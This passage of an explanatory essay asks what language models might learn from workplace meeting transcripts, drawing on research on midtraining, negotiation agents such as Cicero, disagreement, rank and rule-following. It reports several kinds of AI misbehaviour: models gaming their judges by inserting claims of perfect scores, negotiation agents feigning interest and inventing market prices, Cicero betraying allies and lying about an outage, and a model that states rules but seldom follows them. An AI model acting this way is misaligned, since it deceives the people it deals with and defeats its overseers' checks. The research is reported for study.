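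One of the researchers, Noah Goodman, has a commercial interest in the idea. He co-founded the start-up Humans&, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. Scale Venture Partners, an investor in the company, says on its page *Humans&* that the start-up trains models to help users clarify their intentions and negotiate trade-offs.

### Ten billion tokens of public conversation

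Zhou and colleagues tried the same idea on a much larger scale. They combined 62 public datasets into a corpus called OdysSim, with 21.4 million interactions and about 10 billion tokens. It includes Reddit threads, discussions among Wikipedia editors, Supreme Court arguments, film dialogue, chatbot logs and some model-written dialogue. Many sources don't describe the speakers, so the researchers had a model write a short description of who was talking and what they wanted. They gave it only the first 60% of each conversation, so the description couldn't reveal the ending, though it could still reveal earlier remarks.

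They then midtrained Qwen3 models on the corpus. For the model with 8 billion parameters, perplexity on unseen human turns fell from 12.54 to 4.95, a saving of log₂(12.54 / 4.95), or about 1.3 bits per token. The saving varied widely between kinds of data:

| Kind of data | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14.23 | 7.62 | 0.9 |
| Social skills | 17.34 | 9.00 | 0.9 |
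| Reasoning about mental states | 9.72 | 2.01 | 2.3 |
| Role-play | 8.11 | 4.36 | 0.9 |
| Judgements and preferences | 34.17 | 4.03 | 3.1 |

The largest reductions in bits probably come partly from format. Many tests of mental-state reasoning and preference have short answers in a fixed form, so a model can reduce bits substantially by learning to reply with a single letter or a rating, without learning anything about people. The 0.9-bit reduction on conversation is still large, and it is a better guide to what meetings might offer. The corpus also mattered more than model size, since a midtrained model with 0.6 billion parameters reached an overall perplexity of 7.35, well below that of the 8-billion-parameter model before midtraining.

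Midtraining clearly changed the model's style. Its replies became about as long as people's, it used headings and bullet points at nearly the human rate, and it began less than half as many replies with phrases such as "I'd be happy to". The evidence on mental-state reasoning is more mixed. After midtraining, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of 23 benchmark tasks, then trained the midtrained model on the experts' best answers. This table compares the results on some of the tasks with those of the ordinary Qwen3-8B assistant and of the best large commercial model:

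| Task | Ordinary assistant | After midtraining | Final OdysSim model | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM: who knows what in a conversation | 23 | 62 | 80 | 93 |
| Hi-ToM: beliefs about other people's beliefs | 62 | 54 | 79 | 93 |
| ParaToMi: reworded false-belief stories | 67 | 72 | 83 | 99 |
| Social-R1: social reasoning | 54 | 42 | 60 | 79 |
| UserLLM: playing a chatbot's user | 46 | 50 | 90 | 72 |
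| Sotopia-Hard: pursuing goals in difficult social scenes | 28 | 46 | 49 | 32 |

The final model beat much larger ones at imitating users and pursuing social goals, but scored well below them on all four tests of mental-state and social reasoning. The model with midtraining alone scored higher than the ordinary assistant on two of those tests and lower on the other two. The gain on FANToM is the most relevant to meetings, because its characters join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. But the training data included examples from the same family of tests, so reading ordinary conversation can't account for all of that gain.

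Midtraining alone raised the 8-billion-parameter base model's average across all 23 tasks from 26.9 to 41.1. It lowered the 4-billion-parameter base model's average from 47.8 to 39.4 and the 8-billion-parameter assistant's from 48.3 to 43.1. Reinforcement learning without midtraining raised the 8-billion-parameter base model's average to 63.8, and midtraining before reinforcement learning added only 0.8 to that. A model can therefore get much better at predicting human turns without getting better at tasks that are supposed to require understanding people.

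The skills also transferred poorly. The researchers trained five copies of the smallest model, each on one of the five kinds of data. When a copy was tested on a kind it hadn't been trained on, its perplexity was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the copy trained on that kind. A developer who bought a billion words of meeting transcripts might therefore get a model that is good at meetings and little else.

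In another test, the researchers removed the descriptions of the speakers during training. Perplexity rose 13% overall and 25% on role-play, but only 1% on mental-state reasoning. A company's staff list and project history might similarly help a model predict how each person talks without improving its reasoning about what they believe.

The OdysSim models also learned to cheat their judges. In role-played social scenes, one model inserted remarks into the dialogue claiming that its relationship score should be perfect. Another model, whose judge counted mistakes, gave replies such as "I'm fine", which contained nothing to mark wrong. The researchers fixed both problems by changing the rewards.

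Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus consists largely of "performed" behaviour, which people typed for an audience. Transcripts of private meetings could add behaviour that is not performed, although people in a recorded meeting also have an audience.

### What people leave unsaid

More transcripts may not help if the speakers never reveal what they think. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind2Dialogue* that more such dialogue can't by itself teach an assistant to act on unspoken beliefs and goals. They had a language model simulate users whose beliefs, goals and moods changed as they talked. A second model, which could see those hidden states, wrote the assistant's replies. The researchers then trained ordinary models on the replies without showing them the hidden states.

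Training made the models much better at following users' preferences, raising scores on one test by 27 to 41 percentage points. The gains in theory of mind were smaller and less consistent. Qwen and Llama models improved on all three measures, but an OLMo model improved on one and got worse on the other two. A language model also made up the hidden states, so the trained models could only learn how that model portrays people's thinking.

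*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that written-out mental states helped models in role-played social situations, including bargaining, more than training on the remarks alone did.

A company archive might contain some of this missing information about real people. If Ben messages a colleague after the meeting that he would have refused to launch without the test, that message explains his silence. A developer could train a model to predict that message from the transcript, which would reward the model for inferring what Ben thought. Messages like this are another reason a whole archive might be worth more than its transcripts alone, but they would also expose people more.

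### Centaur and its shortcuts

The dispute over a model called Centaur shows how hard it is to infer understanding from good predictions. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on plain-English descriptions of 160 psychology experiments and the more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 participants made in them. The experiments included gambles, memory tests and games that involve learning by trial and error which option pays best. The researchers computed the loss only on the participants' choices.

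On participants it hadn't seen, Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the psychologists' own models. It typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, up from 56% for Llama. It also did better on new experiments. When researchers replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, its loss was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama. These experiments only distantly resemble meetings, because participants chose among a few options and mostly didn't talk to anyone. But critics have checked how Centaur makes its predictions, which is rare for a model trained on human behaviour.

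*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions removed or replaced by an order to always choose option "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks either way. Given only the earlier choices, it still did better on two. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, a person who has just picked the left option several times may well pick it again, whatever the task.

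Centaur's predictions got worse in every altered condition, so these tests don't show that it ignores the task. People do have habits, so it is reasonable for a model to use them, but critics argue that a model which relies on habits will fail when a new situation makes people break them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a human's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that even accurate predictions of behaviour don't explain the thinking behind it.

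A model trained on meetings could use similar shortcuts. If Ben has objected to every early launch date for two years, a model can predict his next objection without having learned that he objects because he worries about security. That model would wrongly predict an objection in the first meeting where the security test is already finished and he is happy to launch.

### Learning from good customer-service agents

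The closest workplace evidence comes from an AI assistant that learned from customer-service chats. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large company that sells business software. The agents answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021.

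This assistant's developer fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on past chats labeled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer gave more weight to chats by top performers, then trained the model further to prefer empathetic, professional replies. Separately, the assistant retrieved links to the company's technical documents for agents. The study can't separate the benefit of these links from that of the suggested replies.

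Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The researchers compared agents who got it earlier with those who got it later or never, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The often-quoted figures of 14% and 34% come from an earlier draft. New agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

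Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as the assistant passing on the habits of the best agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, which supports that interpretation. Agents also kept working faster when the software failed, so they had apparently learned something from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised trial at Alibaba, also found that an AI assistant improved customer ratings most for weaker agents, but the trial doesn't show what the Alibaba system had learned from.

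The labels matter because plain prediction teaches a model to do what people usually do. In a hypothetical set of 100 chats about a login problem, top agents handle 30 and ask a question first, while ordinary agents handle the other 70 and suggest a password reset straight away. A model trained to predict these chats would ask first 30% of the time. If the developer counts each top agent's chat three times, the share rises to 90 out of 160, or 56%. The study didn't compare the assistant with one trained without labels or weights, so nobody knows how much the labels and weights contributed in practice.

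Meetings seldom come with such labels. A support chat ends with the problem solved or unsolved, but a team that chooses an April launch may not know for a year whether the date was right, and the result will depend on much besides the meeting. A developer could use a cruder label, such as whether people did what they had promised. Without any label, the model would learn equally from good and bad meetings. People may also get their way in a meeting just because they are senior, so the model would need something other than rank to identify who is worth imitating.

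### An experiment that would separate prediction, understanding and usefulness

A model predicts Ben if it gives a high probability to what he says next. It understands him if it can tell what he believes and wants, and how he would act if the situation changed. It serves him well if its help leaves him better off. A model can do one of these without the others. When Zhou and colleagues tested how closely models playing customers resembled real ones, Claude Opus 4 scored 59 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62, while people scored 93. Both models are probably better at helping customers than at imitating them. A model that predicted and understood Ben's silence perfectly could still help Maya take advantage of it.

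Researchers could separate these abilities if enough companies and their staff agreed to share recordings. They would start with one pretrained model and make four copies, each trained on the same amount of a different text:

| Training text | What a comparison with real meetings would reveal |
|---|---|
| Real meeting transcripts | – |
| The same transcripts with the speaker labels shuffled | Whether it matters who said what |
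| The same companies' documents and minutes | Whether discussion adds anything to the written record |
| Public meetings and podcasts | Whether private talk adds anything to public talk |

All the tests would use companies that none of the copies had trained on. To measure prediction, the researchers would compare the probabilities the copies gave to people's real next remarks. They would also check whether each copy predicted the right kind of remark, such as an objection, since nobody could guess the exact words. *Speak for Me* (2026) already grades forecasts of the next turn in a meeting by intention, topic and effect on who holds the floor.

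To measure understanding, the researchers would privately ask each participant after a meeting what they had wanted, whether they agreed with the decision, and what they would have said without their manager there. Each copy would answer the same questions from the transcript. The participants' private answers should be closer to the truth than what they said in front of the boss, though people don't always know or admit their motives. This test would need to be much larger than Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of 100 replies. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% correct would take about 1,500 questions per copy if each copy got different questions, and fewer if they all got the same ones.

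To measure usefulness, the researchers would give each copy the same further training to make it an assistant and the same access to documents, then assign the assistants to teams at random. They would count the commitments each team missed and the decisions it later reversed, and ask junior staff as well as managers whether the assistant had helped.

If the copy trained on real meetings predicted remarks better than the other copies but answered the private questions no better, it would have learned mainly how people talk. If it also answered those questions better than the copy trained on public talk, that would be good evidence that private deliberation teaches a model about intentions. The training might still make no difference to the teams, in which case a company would do just as well to let the model look up the transcripts instead of training it on them.

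## What models learn from negotiation, disagreement and rank

Developers have the most to gain from transcripts in which people bargain, argue or give way to someone senior, because the public web has few records of colleagues doing so. But people also have the most reason to hide what they want in these situations. Researchers have mostly studied them through games and role-play, where they know each participant's aims because they assigned those aims or recorded the moves that followed. Meeting transcripts rarely come with that information, so games and role-play probably make learning from real meetings look easier than it would be.

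### Negotiation

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues paid pairs of online workers to divide books, hats and balls by text chat. Each person had private point values for the items, totalling 10, and neither scored anything without a deal. The 5,808 conversations averaged fewer than seven turns, but each came with both people's values and the final split, so a model could learn what people say when they want a particular item.

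The researchers, who worked at Facebook, first trained an agent only to imitate these conversations. They then tried two improvements. One was practice against a fixed copy of the imitation agent, with training that rewarded points. The other was planning, in which the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five endings for each and sent the one with the best average score. They tested every version on people, counting failed negotiations as zero:

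| Agent | Agent's points | Human partner's points | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Practice and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The imitation agent compromised too readily. When the agent with both improvements reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to its partners' 7.1, but people walked away so often that its overall score was no higher than the imitation agent's. It had practised against an opponent that gave in more easily than people do, so it was unprepared for partners who would rather get nothing than yield to a stubborn negotiator.

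Some agents also learned to feign interest in items they didn't value. In one conversation, each of the two hats was worth 5 points to the agent, while the books and the ball were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it "gave up" the books, kept both hats and scored a perfect 10. Rewarding agents for points made deception worthwhile. Lewis and colleagues point out that the people in the training data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom deceive.

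Five years later the company, by then called Meta, built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Before each turn, players exchange private messages in pairs, then all submit their moves at once. They can break their promises. Meta trained Cicero on 40,408 online games with 12.9 million messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The website that hosted the games had removed the players' identities and used software to redact personal details, but *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that using the messages raises privacy concerns.

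Cicero is an unusually close precedent for training on private negotiation because its data came from private messages between Diplomacy players who needed each other's help. The main difference from workplace negotiation is that Diplomacy players expect betrayal and can start over in the next game, while colleagues may remember a broken promise for years.

The researchers wanted to label each message with the moves it was about. The moves players went on to make were unreliable labels, because a player might have lied or later changed plans, so the researchers trained a model to predict two players' moves from their conversation. They trained it only on turns in which a second model, built to detect lies, classified the player as honest. For each message, they gave the first model the conversation up to that point, added an invented agreement between the players, and recorded the moves it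 predicted. On a small test set, these labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

The dialogue model then learned to write each message with the labelled moves as input. During a game, a separate planning system chose the moves and the dialogue model wrote messages to fit them. Giving the dialogue model the moves lowered its perplexity only from 7.94 to 7.70, but raised the share of messages that fitted the plan from 83% to 93%. Information about a speaker's intentions can therefore matter a lot in practice even if it barely improves next-word prediction.

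Cicero also had to judge other players' promises. It didn't try to label messages as lies. In simplified form, its planner predicted that a player would choose the move a with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is how often people make that move after a similar conversation, Q(a) is how much the player would gain from it, and λ sets how much weight habit gets relative to self-interest. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and people who say so attack anyway 10% of the time. If attacking is worth one unit more than withdrawing and λ is 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 45%. With λ at 5, it is only 12%. This method needs a good estimate of what each player stands to gain, which the rules of Diplomacy make possible. Nobody has a comparable score for what Carla gains by agreeing to an April launch.

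Across 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there and, once England was convinced, told Germany it was ready to attack. It also explained a ten-minute outage to a player by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

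In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and human players broke their commitments. They ran 24 games of Diplomacy between people and Cicero, had players enter their planned moves before talking, and compared these plans with the players' messages and final moves. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew that an AI was playing, which may have made them suspicious.

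These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the researchers' software flagged were real. The software also looked for promises about particular moves, so it could miss a false offer of alliance. Still, the two accounts are compatible. Cicero seems to have broken specific promises less often than people did, but it sometimes deceived other players, and Park and colleagues are right to reject a Cicero developer's claim that it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

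Cicero's design explains some of this. The planner revised its moves after every message, so a promise could be accurate when Cicero made it and false by the end of the turn. A filter also blocked messages that would weaken Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its target. The filter kept Cicero from disclosing such plans without requiring it to lie. Workplace negotiators also often withhold their plans without lying.

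*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong models revealed their user's private information and gave up contested positions after little resistance. The paper's method, SocialRL, trains a model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing a job offer and scheduling a meeting. Most of the training uses an outcome reward called utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final deal serves the person the model represents. Training a separate copy on each task raised average utility from 0.389 to 0.619, level with GPT-5.1 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708.

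A separate experiment on four of the tasks used no outcome rewards. The researchers fine-tuned some copies on examples of negotiators' messages and moves. Other copies also learned from notes GPT-5.2 wrote about what the other side wanted and how it would respond.

| Model | Average utility on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.454 |
| Before training, with an instruction to write such notes | 0.353 |
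| Fine-tuned on messages and moves | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned on messages, moves and notes | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.567 |

The notes account for half of the total improvement, but they help only after training. Asking the small model to write them without training made it worse. Trained models that better predicted the other side's next move got better deals, while skill at guessing its preferences made little difference. In other runs on the same four tasks, outcome rewards raised the average from 0.464 to 0.584, a somewhat larger gain, but one of those four copies had first been fine-tuned on examples.

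Imitation again made a model too generous in a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood. Fine-tuning on examples raised the share of games in which the model conceded too much from 17% to 29%, and outcome rewards brought it down to 14%. A developer who has transcripts but no record of who got a good deal can only train by imitation.

The bluffing came from a different source than in 2017. In the second-hand sales, the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned market prices rose from 4% to 30% after fine-tuning on examples, before any outcome rewards. The buyer had no information about market prices, so it must have made some of them up. Leaving out outcome rewards would therefore not guarantee honesty if the examples themselves contained bluffs, as transcripts of real sales calls presumably would. (Whether a model that learns to bluff in negotiations becomes less honest elsewhere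 is a separate question.)

Bargaining skills also transferred unevenly between tasks. Training on one kind of price haggling helped with the other, but training on scheduling lowered utility on the job-offer task from 0.479 to 0.311. Training on an archive full of scheduling calls could therefore make a model worse at negotiating contracts.

### Disagreement

A model that will represent someone in an argument needs to know how people argue. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes, to compare models with people. A buyer and a seller quarrel over a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew, and negotiate about a refund, a negative review and an apology. They took 248 conversations between people, then had each of four models play both sides in 250 more, with personalities and priorities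 matched to the human players'.

For four of their six measures, they calculated

gap = |average distance between two human conversations − average distance between a model's conversation and a human one|.

A gap of zero means a model's dispute differs from a typical human dispute as much as another human dispute would. For the other two measures, the amount of anger and how much speakers adapt to each other's wording, the gap is the difference between the models' average and the human average. The strategy measure compares how often speakers appeal to interests (what each side needs), rights (rules and fairness) and power (threats).

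| Measure | Human baseline | GPT-4.1 gap | GPT-4.1-mini gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash gap | Claude 3.7 Sonnet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words linked to interests, rights and power | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Words linked to disputes in general | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Adapting to the partner's wording | 0.311 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| How anger rises and falls | 0.86 | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
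| Amount of anger | 0.286 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.367 |
| Choice of strategy | 0.127 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 |

All the gaps are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. The models adapted to each other's wording almost exactly as much as people did, and Claude chose strategies in nearly the same proportions as people. The largest gaps were in anger, where GPT-4.1 expressed about 64% more than people and Claude more than twice as much.

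That is surprising because developers train models to be pleasant, but GPT-4.1 also exaggerated conflict when Kamoi and colleagues asked it to include human imperfections. KODIS is a limited guide to how much anger is normal at work, because its players had no job to lose and an angry employee may say little.

The KODIS measures also describe only how the parties argue. At work, disagreement is often useful because somebody knows a fact that the others don't. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong answer and each person holds a private clue to the right one. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to groups of people and groups of models.

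In one task, four people must choose where to send evacuees. The shared facts make a town across the river look attractive. One person knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, and nobody knows that the others lack theirs. On three tasks like this, the average share of correct choices was:

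| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 used the facts better than people did but was worse at bringing them up in discussion. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group score, at 67.1%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

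People are also bad at raising facts that only they know, so meeting transcripts may not teach models to do it. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everybody knew than on facts only one member knew. A model that learned to predict typical meetings would learn to do the same. If the only person who knows an important fact says nothing, the transcript contains no sign that anything is missing. The model would have to see what each person knew beforehand, perhaps from their emails, to learn that someone should have spoken.

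Developers can also improve agents' group decisions without any training. Li and colleagues told agents to begin by sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80%. Adding dissent alone was less reliable. One argumentative agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three original tasks from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A model that learned from meetings only to object more often might therefore make a group's decisions worse.

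### Rank

Whether people speak up depends partly on who is listening. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in aviation and health care, steep differences in authority have repeatedly kept people quiet and contributed to avoidable errors. A model could learn about rank from transcripts even without job titles, because people also reveal their status in how they phrase things.

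In *Echoes of Power* (2012), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues studied discussions among Wikipedia editors and arguments before the US Supreme Court. They counted small words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, which people choose with little thought. For each class of word, they measured how much a speaker B echoes a speaker A:

C = p(B uses the class | A has just used it) − p(B uses the class),

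where both probabilities cover only B's replies to A. If Ben uses words like "some" and "many" in 30% of his replies to Maya, but in 40% of his replies to remarks in which she used one, his score is 0.10. Lawyers echoed justices more than justices echoed lawyers, and editors echoed Wikipedia's administrators more than they echoed other editors. KODIS's measure of adaptation would miss such a difference, because it averages the two directions.

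The Enron emails provide evidence from a real workplace. Gilbert (2012), in *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy*, looked for phrases people used more often when writing to superiors. "Thought you would" suggested that the recipient outranked the sender, while "let's discuss" suggested the opposite. A classifier using such phrases identified emails to superiors with about 70% accuracy. Bramsen, Escobar-Molano and colleagues (2011), in *Extracting Social Power Relationships from Natural Language*, reached nearly 80% when distinguishing messages sent up the hierarchy from those sent down. Their task was probably easier, because Gilbert also had to separate superiors from equals.

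These classifiers were simple by today's standards, so a large language model could probably do better. Even if a company removed every name and job title from its transcripts, many clues to who was in charge would remain. Speech may contain other clues, such as who interrupts whom, if the transcription software labels the speakers correctly.

Recognising rank is useful, since an assistant that helps Ben write to Maya should know that she is his manager. But a model may also learn to overestimate how often senior people are right. Suppose that half of all proposals at a company are good, whoever makes them, but staff agree to 80% of managers' proposals and 50% of junior colleagues'. Staff then accept at least 30 bad proposals in every 100 from managers. A model trained on the transcripts would correctly predict an 80% chance that staff agree to a manager's proposal. If it endorsed managers'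 proposals at the same rate, it would also endorse at least 30 bad ones in every 100.

Learning to predict transcripts doesn't by itself make a model deferential, because the model learns to write Maya's lines as well as Ben's. Later training determines which of them the assistant resembles. But an assistant's position is closer to Ben's, since it takes instructions and tries to satisfy the person giving them, so the habits it learned from junior staff may fit best. Recording could strengthen this effect if employees, like the Federal Reserve's newer members, follow the chair more closely when they know there will be a transcript.

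Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested whether models respond to rank. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rated how positive a film review was. Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. Their instructions described one copy as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". The junior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the senior copy.

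The junior copy may have been responding to expertise rather than authority, since "senior expert" also suggests better judgement and it is sensible to give more weight to an expert. The labels also had less effect when the two models differed in ability. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and called the weaker one senior, both changed their ratings about 75% of the time. Older evidence suggests that models respond to a user's apparent status too. Park and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. These results are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of late 2026 behave.

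*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a cleaner design. In a chain of five agents working on a medical case, the third gives a recommendation that conflicts with clinical guidelines. In some runs, the instructions for the last two agents mention the third agent's experience but warn that authorities can be wrong. Everything else stays the same, so any extra agreement with the third agent in those runs comes from the cue about experience. Developers could run this test on a model before and after training it on meetings. To separate rank from expertise, they would need another version in which the senior person is the head of finance, with no medical training.

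### What the words leave out

When someone gives way in a meeting, they may have changed their mind, given up something they never wanted, or had no choice, and the words can be the same in each case. For example, suppose Carla asks a client to renew a contract for two years, the client wants one, and she says, "Okay, we can live with one year."

Perhaps Carla wanted two years and the client persuaded her that one was fair, so her concession is sincere. Perhaps she needed only one year and asked for two so that she could trade the second for a better price, as the Facebook agent did with its books. Or Maya may have told her that morning to sign on any terms. Suppose the probabilities of these explanations are 50%, 30% and 20%, and Carla would say the same thing in each case. A model then can't improve on those estimates by reading the transcript, however many times it reads it.

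Further evidence e can. If s is her reason and w her words, and if e and w are independent once the reason is known, then

p(s | w, e) ∝ p(s) p(w | s) p(e | s).

In this example p(w | s) is the same for every reason, so only the extra evidence changes the answer. For the table, we assume that a private note or message is 40 times as likely under the reason it points to as under the others, and that Carla is three times as likely to later seek a second year if she really wanted one.

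| What the model sees | Sincere | Tactical | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line alone | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The line, and Carla offering a discount for a second year three months later | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| The line, and her note from before the call: "Only need one year. Ask for two." | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| The line, and Maya's message that morning: "Sign today, whatever they want." | 6% | 3% | 91% |

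The later discount makes a tactical concession less likely, but it doesn't show whether the concession was sincere or forced, because Carla wanted the second year either way. The notes are more informative, but they can also mislead, because people write notes to justify themselves as well as to plan, and Maya may have given some of her orders in the corridor.

The order in which the developer arranges the documents in the training text also matters, because it could affect whether the model gets better at bluffing or at recognising bluffs. If Carla's note comes before the transcript, the model learns how someone with her plan talks, which would help it negotiate for her. Cicero's dialogue model learned roughly the same thing from its labelled moves. If the note comes after the transcript, the model has to predict her plan from her words, which is better practice for understanding other people.

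Most concessions leave no such note, and many have no later outcome that would settle the matter. In those cases the best answer is still 50%, 30% and 20%. An assistant that told the client that Carla had sincerely come round to one year would be wrong half the time.

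## Whether models copy the norms of the workplaces they learn from

Suppose a company has a rule against launching software without a security test, and teams in a hurry break it 30% of the time. A model trained on the company's meetings may be able to state the rule when asked and correctly predict that a rushed team has a 30% chance of skipping the test. But if an employee asks it to draft launch plans and it leaves the test out of 30% of them, it is a bad assistant. Training on transcripts rewards the model for predicting what people do, whether or not they follow the rule.

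*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can know rules but rarely follow them. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13%. The model could still state the rules, and in conversation it claimed to prefer them to profit about as often as before.

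This second model was also less likely to follow the charter when doing so had greater drawbacks. A company's archive could have a similar effect if the handbook states a rule and a few meetings show staff dropping it when it causes problems, such as delaying a launch. However, transcripts show people making this choice, rather than an assistant as in the fine-tuning examples.

### What meetings show about norms

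Workplace handbooks rarely explain how to apply their rules. Transcripts might show that Ben's team skips the security test when it corrects a spelling mistake but never when it changes how customers pay, and that Maya always tells the client. A model trained only on the handbook might delay the spelling correction for a week by requiring the test. It might also miss criticism and refusals, which staff often phrase indirectly.

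*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared more than 600 workplace emails that people and models wrote for a simulation of office life. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied more. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic. Real transcripts could show a model a wider range of acceptable behaviour. But when models judged the emails, stronger models preferred subtler messages than weaker ones did, so some tact seems to come with general ability.

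The same meetings would also show teams deciding what not to tell a client, blaming a colleague who isn't there, or weighing a safety repair against the quarter's sales. The others in the room may not object, particularly if the boss suggested it. Enron's emails contain plenty of ordinary courtesy alongside the conduct regulators were investigating, and a model trained to predict them learns from both.

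The firms that record their meetings and sell the transcripts are a narrow sample of workplaces. A model that learned how frank to be from American software startups might misjudge what is polite in a Japanese factory or safe in a hospital. There seem to be no published figures on how often people in private meetings conceal things or blame others unfairly, or on how much either varies between countries. Without them, nobody can say whether a typical archive would teach a model more good habits than bad ones.

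### Training on stories about AI

Experiments on how training text shapes a model's conduct have mostly used text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the material about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The researchers gave two more models artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a serious choice and acts badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

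They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents dealt with situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any assistant training:

| Training data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
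|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

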